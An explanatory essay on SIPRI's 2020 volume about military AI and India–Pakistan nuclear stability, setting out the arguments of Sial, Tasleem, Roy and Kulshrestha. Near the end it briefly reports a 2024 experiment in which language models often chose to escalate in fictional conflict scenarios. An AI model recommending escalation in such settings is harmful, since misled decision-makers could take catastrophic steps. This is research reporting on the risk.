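# Sadia Tasleem, Saima Aman Sial and the Pakistani view in SIPRI's 2020 volume on AI and South Asian nuclear risk

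## Who wrote the Pakistani chapter, and what Sadia Tasleem has written

Saima Aman Sial wrote the chapter on Pakistan in Petr Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays on what military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could mean for the nuclear rivalries of South Asia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control, published the collection in April 2020. Sadia Tasleem, a Pakistani scholar of nuclear strategy, did not write a chapter in it, although some references credit her with one. The volume's introduction and author notes name eight contributors: Maaike Verbruggen, Kritika Roy, Dmitry Stefanovich, Sanatan Kulshrestha, Petr Topychkanov, Saima Aman Sial, Yanitra Kumaraguru and Malinda Meegoda. Sial is the only Pakistani among them.

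India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have been enlarging their arsenals since. India also has a nuclear rivalry with China. In the late 1980s, an Indian minister had already told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems were in danger of becoming ever more automated. Few scholars had examined this concern in South Asia, and SIPRI commissioned the volume partly to fill that gap. It is the third in a series, after volumes on the Euro-Atlantic region and East Asia, and it grew out of a workshop in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019. That same month, India and Pakistan had a military crisis in which both sides flew combat aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons.

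The book has three parts. Four essays describe the technology that armed forces in the United States, Europe, Russia and India are building or want. Two, by Topychkanov and Sial, discuss how it affects stability between India and Pakistan. The last two, both by Sri Lankan authors, propose remedies. Kumaraguru wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Meegoda prefers confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, which lower the risk of misreading the other side. Topychkanov, a Russian researcher at SIPRI, edited the book and wrote the conclusions.

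In 2020 Sial was a senior research officer at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad and associate editor of its journal, *CISS Insight*. She had a master's degree in strategic studies from Islamabad's National Defence University and had been a visiting fellow at several institutes in the United States and South Korea. In her chapter, she describes AI as both a help and a danger to deterrence between India and Pakistan.

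### The terms of the debate

Topychkanov admits that strategic stability has many definitions. He adopts one that goes back to the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, in which stability means that nuclear-armed countries are confident that an adversary cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. A country can lose this confidence without losing any missiles if it comes to believe that the other side could find and destroy them. Topychkanov also mentions a narrower notion, first-strike stability, which holds when neither side's leaders have a reason to strike first or expect the other side to. He thinks first-strike stability may still fit South Asia, but doubts that the broader ideas of stability developed after the Cold War do.

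The underlying concept is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If enough weapons would survive a first strike, an enemy has little to gain by launching one. Countries protect this ability largely by hiding their weapons. In Topychkanov's volume, Verbruggen gives the example of the missile submarines that Russia, Britain and the United States rely on. Counterforce attacks threaten this ability by targeting an adversary's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. An attacker has to find a weapon before destroying it, so counterforce depends on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). It also depends on accuracy, and Verbruggen points out that precise enough conventional weapons could threaten hardened launchers that until now only a nuclear warhead could destroy.

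Pre-emption is striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. A country that doubts its weapons would survive such an attack may want to use them before it loses them, and an adversary that expects this has its own reason to strike first.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment that keep nuclear weapons safe and transmit orders to use them. In Pakistan, the National Command Authority heads this system. Tasleem has written repeatedly about how far down the chain of command it might have to delegate its powers.

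### Pakistan's doctrine as Tasleem reconstructs it

Tasleem teaches in the Department of Defence and Strategic Studies at Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad. She is also a doctoral candidate at the University of British Columbia, where she studies the practices and social structures that have made nuclear deterrence such a dominant idea in Pakistan, according to *Sadia Tasleem*, a profile from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (APLN). She previously worked at the National Defence University's research institute. In 2014–15 she held a fellowship for a project on building a constituency in Pakistan for unilateral nuclear arms control, according to South Asian Voices' *Sadia Tasleem*. This cause is unusual in Pakistan, where, by her own later account, officials, officers and analysts at government-funded institutes write most of the literature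 on deterrence.

Pakistan has never published a nuclear doctrine. Its officials argue that stating a threshold would show an enemy how far it could go without provoking a nuclear response. Tasleem (2016), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, pieces the doctrine together from official statements, interviews, missile tests and the writings of Pakistani strategists. She finds that it aims to deter an Indian attack, conventional or nuclear, and to deny India a victory if deterrence fails.

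Parts of Pakistan's nuclear doctrine have not changed since 1998. Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because India's conventional forces are stronger and the gap is growing. It has also kept to a moratorium on nuclear tests, though an Indian test might end it. The official label for the doctrine has changed. It began as "minimum credible deterrence", which was meant to prevent an arms race, but officials also called the minimum "dynamic", so it rose with each Indian advance. They later dropped the word "minimum", then adopted "full-spectrum deterrence", the claim that nuclear weapons can deter aggression at every level of conflict. By 2016 they were using both phrases together.

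Pakistan's hardware has changed most. Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile, is Pakistan's response to Cold Start, the popular name for an Indian Army plan to make a rapid, limited thrust into Pakistani territory. Shaheen III has a range of 2,750 kilometres. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority, said in 2015 that its purpose was to reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might otherwise base a second-strike force out of range. Cruise missiles fall between the two in range, and one was developed to get past the missile defences India is building.

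Tasleem infers from these weapons that Pakistan has moved from threatening massive retaliation to threatening a graduated response, and that it may be adding counterforce targets to a list that long consisted of cities and other civilian or mixed targets. She writes that it is far from clear how the wider list would improve deterrence.

The new weapons also fit badly with the recessed deterrence Pakistan has practised, in which a country does not deploy its nuclear weapons and stores the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Control is centralised, and the arrangement is slow but fairly safe. A Nasr battery in storage does little to stop a fast armoured thrust, and a battery at the front may be useless unless its commander has authority to fire. Delegating that authority raises the risk of inadvertent use, or of militants seizing a weapon. A battery near the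 border is also an obvious target for pre-emption. Critics whom Tasleem cites add that Pakistan lacks the fissile material to field Nasr in large numbers. Tasleem also rejects the diplomat Munir Akram's call for higher alert and missiles in silos, arguing that he exaggerates India's capabilities and ignores the dangers of deploying weapons in advance.

She then describes how a war could turn nuclear. A terrorist attack in India like the one on Mumbai, or a clash over Kashmir, could lead to Indian air strikes or a limited invasion. If Pakistan's conventional defences broke, its leaders would feel they had to use nuclear weapons or see their deterrent exposed as a bluff. Pakistan might also strike first if it feared that India's growing strength was about to leave it disarmed, though she calls the common argument that missile defence would embolden India entirely hypothetical for now. The last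 route is a breakdown of command and control, including a false alarm during a crisis.

Tasleem is most alarmed by the lack of any visible plan for stopping such a war once it has begun. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani officer, says that neither country has much idea how to de-escalate except by bringing in the United States. The scholar Rifaat Hussain finds no clarity on the subject in Pakistani thinking. The retired brigadier Tughral Yamin disagrees and insists that the leadership has thoroughly war-gamed deterrence under various contingencies. Public statements cannot settle the question, because officials would be equally silent if the plans were secret or if they had neglected to make any. Tasleem leaves both possibilities open.

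Tasleem names three things that helped to contain past crises: deterrence itself, outside diplomacy, and the physical separation of warheads from launchers. Battlefield missiles would end that separation. She proposes, among other steps, a binding commitment by both countries to keep talking during a crisis, and agreements with states that have advanced reconnaissance, so that India and Pakistan could each check what they believe about the other. She does not think Pakistan needs a bigger arsenal, and judges that what it had in 2016 may well have been enough for the modest aims of deterring war and denying India victory.

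### The borrowing from NATO

Graduated response has a precedent in NATO's 1960s strategy of flexible response. NATO believed that Soviet conventional forces were stronger than its own, so it relied on tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms for battlefield use, and threatened to use them first if conventional defence failed. In *Nuclear Emulation*, Tasleem and Dalton (2019) argue that Pakistan adopted the strategy's concepts and its unsolved problems without most of what it would need to carry the strategy out. Toby Dalton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington.

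Their evidence is mostly a survey of what Pakistanis write and read. They counted 890 articles in three leading national security journals over roughly twenty years. Of these, 97 dealt with nuclear subjects, and 31 with Pakistan's deterrence needs or deterrence between India and Pakistan. Twenty-three of those 31 referred to American or NATO policy in the Cold War, mainly as the standard model for explaining or defending Pakistan's choices. Seven of the nine best-known Pakistani books on nuclear weapons made the same comparison, some to argue for alternatives. They also drew some 400 opinion pieces on nuclear issues from about 15,000 newspaper articles. They report that NATO's strategy was prominent in the pieces about deterrence, but give no count. In twelve university syllabuses and interviews with a dozen scholars, they found the same influences: Bernard Brodie, Henry Kissinger and Thomas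 Schelling, American strategists whose classic books date from the 1950s and 1960s.

The reading does not go very deep. Pakistani writers cite Brodie more than perhaps any other Western strategist, but the vast majority of the citations are to a single 1946 passage in which he wrote that the purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars. They hardly mention NATO's later quarrels over whether tactical weapons could work. They also hardly mention China, although it has cooperated with Pakistan on nuclear technology and built its own first arsenal with similarly limited money and know-how.

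The strategist Shireen Mazari's change of position is an example of this borrowing. In 2002 she wrote that battlefield nuclear weapons were unsuitable for a country as narrow as Pakistan, because it could not separate the battlefield from the strategic area behind it. By 2014, three years after the first test of the Nasr missile, she was defending them as a way to fill a gap in deterrence, although Pakistan's geography had not changed. Tasleem and Dalton saw her as joining a large group of the missile's supporters, many of whom justified it with Western ideas.

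The gap between concept and practice is widest on first use. A credible threat to go first requires forces at high readiness, early warning, and good intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and the two authors see none of these in the public information on Pakistan's programme. Tactical weapons raise further doubts about whether Pakistan would fire one as a warning or many to stop an advance, and whether it would do so on its own soil or India's. Pakistani analysts tend to say that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence. Many Indian analysts conclude instead that Pakistan has no convincing answer, which leaves room for a limited war below the nuclear threshold. If they are right, the weapons make the kind of attack they are meant to prevent more likely.

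One objection is that Pakistan, quite unlike NATO, keeps its weapons undeployed and off alert. Tasleem and Dalton reply that changes in posture take time to follow changes in thinking. They note that Americans were discussing launch on warning (firing before incoming missiles land) in 1958 but met the technical requirements only in 1979. The reply is partly persuasive, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because any current difference from NATO can be treated as temporary.

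Pakistani analysts who cite NATO may have taken an idea from it, or they may only be defending a decision already made for other reasons. Tasleem and Dalton themselves describe analysts using the precedent as a defense, as if to say that what worked for NATO cannot be wrong for Pakistan. Yamin rejects the comparison outright, because Pakistan has no territory to give up. The survey also does not measure how often strategists in India or elsewhere cite the same American books. It therefore establishes a shared vocabulary very well, but an influence on actual planning less well. As evidence of that influence, Tasleem and Dalton rely partly on American participants in informal talks, who report that senior Pakistani officers privately acknowledged having studied NATO's experience. Tasleem and Dalton concede that information on operational practice is too thin for a firm verdict.

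Tasleem and Dalton cite Sial in their article, which is further proof that she and Tasleem are different people. They complain that Pakistani writing on sea-based nuclear weapons neglects the technical difficulty of keeping submarines safe from attack, and their note there lists three articles, including Sial's 2018 case for a Pakistani sea-based deterrent.

### After the war of May 2025

Tasleem's most recent statement on deterrence is sharper. In *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, published on 11 August 2026, Tasleem (2026) calls the promise of full-spectrum deterrence "huge but false". India and Pakistan had fought a short, limited war in May 2025, in which India struck deep inside Pakistan. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the crisis, and they gave Pakistan's leaders no way out of it.

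Part of her evidence is how Pakistan marked two anniversaries in May 2026. The state celebrated the first anniversary of the war on a grand scale, while officials marked the anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests with a few brief messages on social media. Posters of military success filled Islamabad, but they didn't show nuclear-capable missiles. She reads this as a sign that the country's strategic elite has had to face the limits of the bomb. But she also explains that the army, after a severe crisis of legitimacy, gains more from battlefield success than from weapons that scientists built and a civilian government decided to test. That motive alone could explain the posters, whatever the generals think of deterrence.

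Her account of the fighting is more important. She argues that any Pakistani missile, even one with a conventional warhead, might have looked to India like the start of a nuclear attack, so the arsenal narrowed Pakistan's own options. She notes that reports that the National Command Authority was meeting, or about to meet, came shortly before the United States announced a ceasefire. In 2016 she had described a similar pattern, in which neither country had a visible plan for controlling escalation and outside diplomacy helped end the fighting.

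Tasleem appears to have published nothing on AI or autonomous weapons as of December 2026, and the August article discusses neither. She comes closest to the SIPRI volume's subject in half a sentence of *Nuclear Emulation*, where she and Dalton expect "new technologies such as cyber capabilities" to compound the risks that Pakistan would take on by copying NATO. They also note the lack of early warning and ISR, but do not say whether AI could or should supply them.

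## Saima Aman Sial's argument about AI and India–Pakistan deterrence

Sial thinks AI could supply part of what Tasleem and Dalton found missing in Pakistan's forces, above all early warning. She also fears that it could make Indian sensors and weapons good enough to find and destroy Pakistan's missile launchers. Both countries might then keep their nuclear forces closer to launch, which would make any crisis more dangerous. She makes this case in six pages of Topychkanov's volume, starting with how Pakistan controls its weapons.

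### Pakistan's command system and the uses of AI

Sial calls the command system "assertive", meaning the centre keeps physical control of the warheads. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) is its secretariat. Commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles and aircraft but the SPD holds the warheads, so no commander can launch a nuclear weapon alone. Pakistan may separate its weapons further. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, quotes Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of the country's missile development complex, who said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts at different places and assembles it only at the last moment.

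Every nuclear-armed country must ensure that its weapons are always available when leaders order their use, and never otherwise. Specialists call this the always–never dilemma. In peacetime Pakistan leans towards "never". Sial cites scholars who put preventing unauthorised use ahead of being able to fire, because losing control of a weapon could start a war by accident. She says Pakistan follows this principle closely, partly because of foreign scrutiny after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

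Nuclear-armed submarines would move Pakistan from recessed deterrence to what Sial calls a ready arsenal, with shorter launch times, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads rather than leave them in storage on land. Pakistan has been slow to make this change. It has announced no test of its submarine-launched missile, the Babur-3, since 2018, and Kristensen and colleagues still described the missile as in development in 2025.

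On land, the main difficulty is geography. India and Pakistan share a border, so missiles would arrive very quickly, and launchers are easier to strike and harder to hide than in a larger or more distant country. Sial therefore expects Pakistan to want AI for early warning, for recognising targets automatically and for helping leaders understand a fast-moving situation. She is less hopeful about using it to simulate a nuclear war, because there is no data from such a war. She also reports that Pakistan's strategic organisations already use fingerprint, retina and face recognition to control entry to sensitive sites. She saw such controls on visits to the SPD, and they are her only first-hand evidence of AI in the nuclear establishment.

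Her other Pakistani example is weaker evidence of AI than it appears. She describes a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System that shows leaders the state of all strategic forces around the clock. Her source, Ahmed's *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (2016), quotes Adil Sultan, an SPD official, who did not mention AI. In September 2012, Pakistan test-fired a cruise missile partly to check that the missile worked with the system. A military spokesman quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a digital network that let commanders follow the missile's flight in real time. He did not mention AI either, and a network can do this with ordinary software. Yet later in the SIPRI volume, Topychkanov lists the system among those that AI enables, while admitting that outsiders cannot analyse how much AI it contains.

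Sial says Pakistan needs technology that helps in "compressing the time frame for decision-making", but she later counts compressed decision time among the dangers. The two statements can be reconciled, because a missile's flight time is fixed and every minute that software saves in detecting and analysing it gives leaders another minute to think. Sial hints at this when she notes that the Cold War superpowers hoped AI would give their leaders more time. But a government could also use the saved minutes to launch sooner, and she gives no reason to expect that it would use them to think instead. Speed is also of little use while Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its launchers, because it could not fire before an incoming missile landed. Faster decisions would help mainly if Pakistan gave up this recessed posture, which she presents as a safeguard.

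Sial writes that Pakistan's political leaders would keep the launch decision, even with less time to react. She cites no Pakistani policy for this but points to the Soviet Union, which built an automated command system called Perimetr and meant to activate it only if an attack threatened to wipe out the leadership.

### How better surveillance could lead to a crisis

Pakistan protects its missiles by hiding and moving them. AI could help India search surveillance data for launchers and guide weapons to them more accurately. Pakistan would then be less sure that enough of its force would survive an Indian first strike. Sial expects Pakistan to respond with stronger defences or with more mobile launchers that can avoid detection. Eventually both countries might shift from what she calls deterrence to readiness, cutting the time they need to decide on a first strike. In a crisis, each would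 have more reason to fear that the other was about to strike first.

Sial worries that India could also set this off with conventional missiles, and the war of May 2025 gives that worry some support. India fired conventional missiles at several Pakistani bases, and did not need AI to do so. Kristensen and colleagues report that the bases that later needed repairs included facilities at Sargodha, close to underground tunnels that may serve Pakistan's missile forces. Local videos suggested an explosion at the tunnel site, though an Indian air marshal denied targeting it. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, India may in future hint at counterforce strikes against Pakistan's nuclear weapons and command system.

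Sial's account of Pakistan's response is the least developed part of her argument. Dispersed launchers, like Nasr, are little use in a sudden attack unless their warheads go with them, and that would weaken the central control she praises at the start. She does not say whether Pakistan would accept this. She also treats Pakistan's posture as a reaction to India, whereas Tasleem and Dalton trace part of it to ideas borrowed from NATO. Pakistan does react to India, but it has options besides the two she lists. One is the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads, which it tested in 2017 and 2023. After the first test, Pakistan said the aim was to keep its missiles effective against missile defences.

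### An illustration with 30 launchers

A hypothetical example, not Sial's, helps explain why a modest improvement in Indian targeting could alarm Pakistan. Suppose Pakistan has 30 launchers, and an Indian strike destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 30 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*³⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
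|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | about 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | about 21% |

India's success rate against a single launcher has gone up by less than a fifth, but Pakistan's risk of losing every launcher is more than 170 times higher. Building more launchers would be expensive, because at a success rate of 0.95 Pakistan would need 120 to get back to an average of six survivors.

India would see the same numbers differently. Even at 0.95, there is a 79% chance that at least one launcher survives, and one could be enough to destroy a city. So Pakistan might panic about a strike that India would still be mad to attempt. Missile defence complicates this a little, because if each surviving launcher fires one missile and India stops half of them, an average of three get through in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

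The independence assumption understates the risk of losing every launcher, because one advance in surveillance could expose many at once. Suppose India's tracking is equally likely to work well, making *p* 0.95 for every launcher, or badly, making it 0.65. The average *p* is still 0.8 and an average of six launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.1% to about 11%.

Real launchers also share bases. Kristensen and colleagues think Pakistan may have eight or nine missile garrisons. One of them, Pano Aqil, is 85 kilometres from the Indian border and has garage space for roughly 50 vehicles, some of which are probably support trucks. A strike on the garrison before its launchers dispersed could destroy them all. An attack on the warhead stores or the command system could also disable launchers that were not hit. But shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too, since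 a disguise that works against India's software once may work everywhere.

The size of Pakistan's nuclear force is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 170 warheads. They cite a US intelligence figure of "fewer than 50" launchers each for the Shaheen-II and the Ghauri, two of its medium-range missiles.

### The Indian weapons on Sial's list

Sial bases her claim that India is moving towards counterforce and pre-emption mostly on its weapons. India has agreed to buy five regiments of the Russian S-400 air defence system for $5.2 billion, and is developing two missile interceptors. It is putting BrahMos cruise missiles on Su-30 aircraft and extending their range. It has launched 104 satellites on one rocket, which she takes as a sign that it could put several warheads on one missile, although warheads, unlike satellites, must survive re-entry and reach separate targets.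 It also destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019.

She does not show that any of these depends on AI. They support a different claim, that India is getting better at precise attack and missile defence, which would hold even if her chapter never mentioned AI. She gives no example of India using AI to find mobile launchers, which is the evidence she most needs. The fear is also older than the debate about AI. In 2016 Ahmed predicted that India's new aircraft, armed drones and better reconnaissance would lead it to plan pre-emptive strikes on Pakistan's short-range missiles. AI might speed up such a change, but Sial's evidence does not show that it has.

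Sial gives the most weight to India's anti-satellite test and builds a scenario on it, in which India destroys a Pakistani military satellite and a crisis follows. She argues that Pakistan already knows the same technology can hit its long-range missiles, and that automatic target recognition and better surveillance would further move both countries towards readiness.

Sial's statement that India's anti-satellite test demonstrated an ability to target Pakistan's missiles goes too far. The test did use a missile defence interceptor, and Tellis (2019), in *India's ASAT Test*, says it undoubtedly validated several missile defence technologies, including the interceptor's infrared sensor and the system that steers it in its final approach. This was a real advance, and a commentator argued in the South China Morning Post article *How India's breakthrough as an 'elite space power' devalues discovery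 and innovation* that it would give Pakistan pause. But a satellite is an easier target than a missile. An analysis from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explains that satellites follow repeated, predictable orbits and that an attacker can choose the moment in advance. A missile defender cannot choose the moment and may also face countermeasures. India had put this target into a low orbit itself only weeks earlier, and its first attempt, in February, still failed. Hitting one cooperative target in space did not show that India could stop a Pakistani missile attack.

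India also has no obvious reason to attack a Pakistani satellite. Tellis is confident that India's anti-satellite test was a message to China, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007. *Soft Kill or Hard Kill*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, quotes the scholar Vipin Narang as saying that India could knock out Pakistan's "very few satellites" if Pakistan attacked India's first. Having so few satellites makes each one more valuable to Pakistan, but it also means India would gain little by attacking them first.

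### Deepfakes and beliefs about AI

Part of Sial's argument is more about what each side believes than about weapons. She thinks AI could help defend command networks by spotting intruders, which would make deterrence more stable, but that attackers could also use it to spread deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio). She says the crisis that began on 14 February 2019 with an attack in Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, showed how manipulated information can lead to escalation.

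Sial does not claim in the chapter that anyone used deepfakes in 2019. *AI, Crisis Escalation, and Strategic Stability* (Sial 2025), an essay published on 4 March 2025 on the blog of CISS, the Islamabad institute where she used to work, goes further. She writes that AI-driven manipulation of social media stirred up nationalism in both countries after Pulwama, but offers no evidence that AI was decisive. The essay also includes a better precedent, though it did not involve AI. During the Mumbai attacks of 2008, Pakistan's president took a call from someone posing as India's foreign minister and threatening war. Officials eventually established that it was a hoax. A cloned voice could make a similar call much harder to detect. It is less clear who would want to make one, and Topychkanov reports that some participants at the Colombo workshop doubted terrorists would use AI this way.

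One of the best points in Sial's chapter is her caveat that India and Pakistan may set their nuclear postures according to how much AI each thinks the other has adopted, and that secrecy makes the real level hard to know. This partly answers the complaint that the Indian weapons she discusses do not use AI, because Pakistani planners might fear that they do. It also makes her theory very hard to test, because if a rumour is enough to change a country's posture, we can predict little about what Pakistan will do from India's actual progress in AI.

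A paper publicised by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a similar idea further. It argues that AI gives armed forces a clearer picture of each other but also makes them more suspicious, until each side reads even restraint as preparation for an attack. Sial describes Pakistan's fear of losing its weapons. In the paper's account, India and Pakistan also lose the ability to reassure each other, and adding launchers would not restore it.

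### SIPRI's 2025 analysis and Sial's later essay

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, June 2025), concentrates on AI outside nuclear weapon systems. Sial often does not distinguish clearly between AI inside and outside these systems. At one point she says AI in India's nuclear systems threatens Pakistan's second-strike capability, although the surveillance and conventional missiles in her argument could threaten it without any change to India's nuclear forces.

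Chernavskikh and Palayer's account of counterforce is close to Sial's. They argue that autonomous systems could help find and destroy mobile missiles, submarines and command posts, and that a country fearing such an attack might strike first. They say smaller and less varied arsenals, including Pakistan's, are more exposed. Unlike Sial, they add that even with AI, destroying hardened and scattered targets takes a great deal of conventional or nuclear firepower.

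They also worry about countries using the same equipment for conventional and nuclear missions, because an attack on a conventional force can then look like an attack on the nuclear one. This applies to Pakistan, since Kristensen and colleagues think all its nuclear launchers can also carry conventional warheads.

Sial differs most from Chernavskikh and Palayer over software that helps people make decisions. Sial mostly counts it as a benefit, while they treat it as a separate route to nuclear war. Such software may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and officers under pressure tend to accept its output without checking it, which is known as automation bias. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is much better at sorting data than at judging an enemy's intentions, which is what leaders most need to know in a nuclear crisis. They also cite a 2024 experiment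 in which language models often chose to escalate in fictional scenarios, though today's models are far more capable than those tested.

This makes Sial's prediction that politicians will keep the launch decision less reassuring. A prime minister with sole authority to launch could still act on a false assessment that software had produced and nobody had time to question.

More recent work on the region also looks beyond nuclear systems. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that the spread of AI through conventional forces is already changing how a conflict there might escalate, although AI is not yet running nuclear launch systems. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, predict an arms race with India in the lead and Pakistan forced to follow, much as Sial did.

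Sial had become more worried about automated warning by 2025. Her main example is an accident on 9 March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. India blamed a technical malfunction. Sial argues that if Pakistan's air defences had used AI to respond automatically, the result could have been catastrophic. The accident is poor evidence about AI, which played no part in her account of it, but better evidence for keeping people in charge, because Pakistan did not retaliate.

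Sial also suggests that better AI warning could tempt India to adopt launch on warning, despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. She notes that India's defence minister said in 2019 that this promise would depend on circumstances. But launch on warning requires weapons that can be fired within minutes, and in June 2025 Chernavskikh and Palayer still described India as typically storing its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime.

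## How the Indian chapters differ from the Pakistani one

Sial writes about AI mainly as something that could make India more dangerous to Pakistan. The two Indian authors in Topychkanov's volume address other subjects. Kritika Roy, in 2020 a research analyst at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, considers how fast India's armed forces are likely to adopt AI. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral who specialised in the quality of naval weapons, considers how destructive conventional weapons could become. Neither was replying to Sial, so some of their differences with her are in subject rather than opinion.

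### Roy on why India will be slow

Roy distinguishes between AI that supports the armed forces and AI in mission-critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and missiles. She thinks support uses will come easily because Indian companies already have the expertise and could pass on at least the basics without much effort. Her examples include a small surveillance drone that navigates by itself and robots that check parts of the Tejas combat aircraft for flaws. The state's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) was also developing software to filter and combine battlefield data for commanders.

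India's procurement process avoids risk and adopts new military technology slowly. In 2018 a defence ministry task force recommended that India become a significant power in military AI, and its list of fields included nuclear warfare. Roy still sees no clear sign that machine learning is about to enter mission-critical systems. She does not rule it out, but expects it to take many years and probably another revolution in AI. Topychkanov adds that neither Indian author names a CAIR product with a direct link to nuclear forces, although the centre had worked on AI for strategic systems for at least two decades.

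Roy also sees good reasons for caution. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of a missile attack was a false alarm. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another in ways nobody had foreseen, and the US stock market lost about $1 trillion. Roy asks readers to imagine autonomous weapons reacting to one another in the same way on a battlefield. Testing each side's system on its own would not reveal this problem.

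However, slow procurement may hold India back less than Roy suggests. It mostly delays the purchase of new weapons, but India can add software by updating a radar or missile it already owns. Roy says that India sees AI more as a way to improve existing systems than as a replacement for them.

### Kulshrestha on swarms and new explosives

Kulshrestha starts with nanoenergetic materials, which are mixtures of a fuel and an oxidiser, such as aluminium and molybdenum oxide, whose tiny particles have a very large surface area for their weight. They react faster than ordinary explosives. Small warheads made from them could arm swarms of drones that use AI to coordinate with one another. One research group he cites used cheap, off-the-shelf components to build robot swarms that could search an area, follow a leader or defend a perimeter.

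He concludes that a swarm could be as devastating as a nuclear attack, without the radiation, and could replace tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

The number of drones this would take depends on the explosive. Kulshrestha expects explosive power to double, but elsewhere he cites a prediction that the new materials could match today's explosives at as little as a hundredth of the mass. The second figure cannot be right if it refers to energy, because aluminium and molybdenum oxide release roughly as much heat per kilogram as TNT, and making the particles smaller speeds up the reaction without adding energy.

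A rough calculation, not his, shows what the factor of two would mean. The area that a blast damages grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so many small explosions cover more ground than one large explosion of the same total energy. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15 million kilograms of TNT. If each drone carried one kilogram of explosive twice as powerful as TNT, the number needed to cover the same area would be

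15,000,000^(2/3) ÷ 2^(2/3) ≈ 38,000.

This comparison assumes perfect spacing and no losses. It also overstates the drones' destructiveness relative to a nuclear weapon, because a small blast is much briefer and does less harm to large buildings at the same peak pressure, and because the comparison leaves out the fires that a nuclear explosion starts.

If AI can guide each drone to a tank, a radar or a transformer, a swarm of a few hundred might stop an armoured column or black out a region without being able to flatten a city. Kulshrestha's claim about tactical nuclear weapons is therefore much more plausible than his comparison with an early atomic bomb.

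Kulshrestha's chapter also covers very small nuclear explosives, weighing a few kilograms and yielding at most tens of tonnes of TNT. He thinks their owner could carry out a devastating assault without breaking the taboo on striking first. This is hard to accept, since such a weapon would still be nuclear. In the version on his own website, *Indian perspective on massive damage potential of advanced military technologies* (Kulshrestha, 2020), he adds that these devices fall within the limits of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and escape its "no first use" restrictions. In fact, the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and contains no restrictions on first use. SIPRI's version omits the passage.

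Kulshrestha says these weapons need debate and scrutiny, and suggests international safeguards. He is more enthusiastic about robotic sentinels, armed machines that could guard India's disputed borders with less risk to its soldiers. Topychkanov objects that a false alarm from such a machine could start a fight, and that the other side might take its deployment as preparation for an attack.

### Common ground

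All three authors think AI could either steady or unsettle deterrence. Roy says better detection could help a government understand what its rival is doing or verify an agreement, but could also give it a false picture and prompt a pre-emptive strike. Like Sial, she fears that making offensive weapons more capable could frighten an opponent into attacking first. Kulshrestha makes a similar argument about the warheads themselves. He expects tiny electronic and mechanical safety devices to make nuclear weapons more reliable, but says this could also give them new military roles.

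Roy and Sial both worry about manipulated data. Sial writes about deepfakes that could inflame a crisis, while Roy is more concerned with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. Kulshrestha does not raise the subject.

### A survey of Indian and Pakistani experts

Two Indians and one Pakistani cannot speak for their countries, and the two Indians disagree about how soon the technology will matter. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) offers a somewhat broader sample. Its three authors work with the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, which invited 109 specialists to take a survey in July and August 2024. Forty-four replied: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside the region. Respondents rated eleven technologies from 1 (highly negative effect)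 to 7 (highly positive effect), first for preventing crises between India and Pakistan and then for managing them. They could skip any technology they did not know well.

These are the average scores for the four uses of AI and for the four weapons that most divided Indians from Pakistanis:

| Technology | Prevention, Indians | Prevention, Pakistanis | Management, Indians | Management, Pakistanis |
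|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
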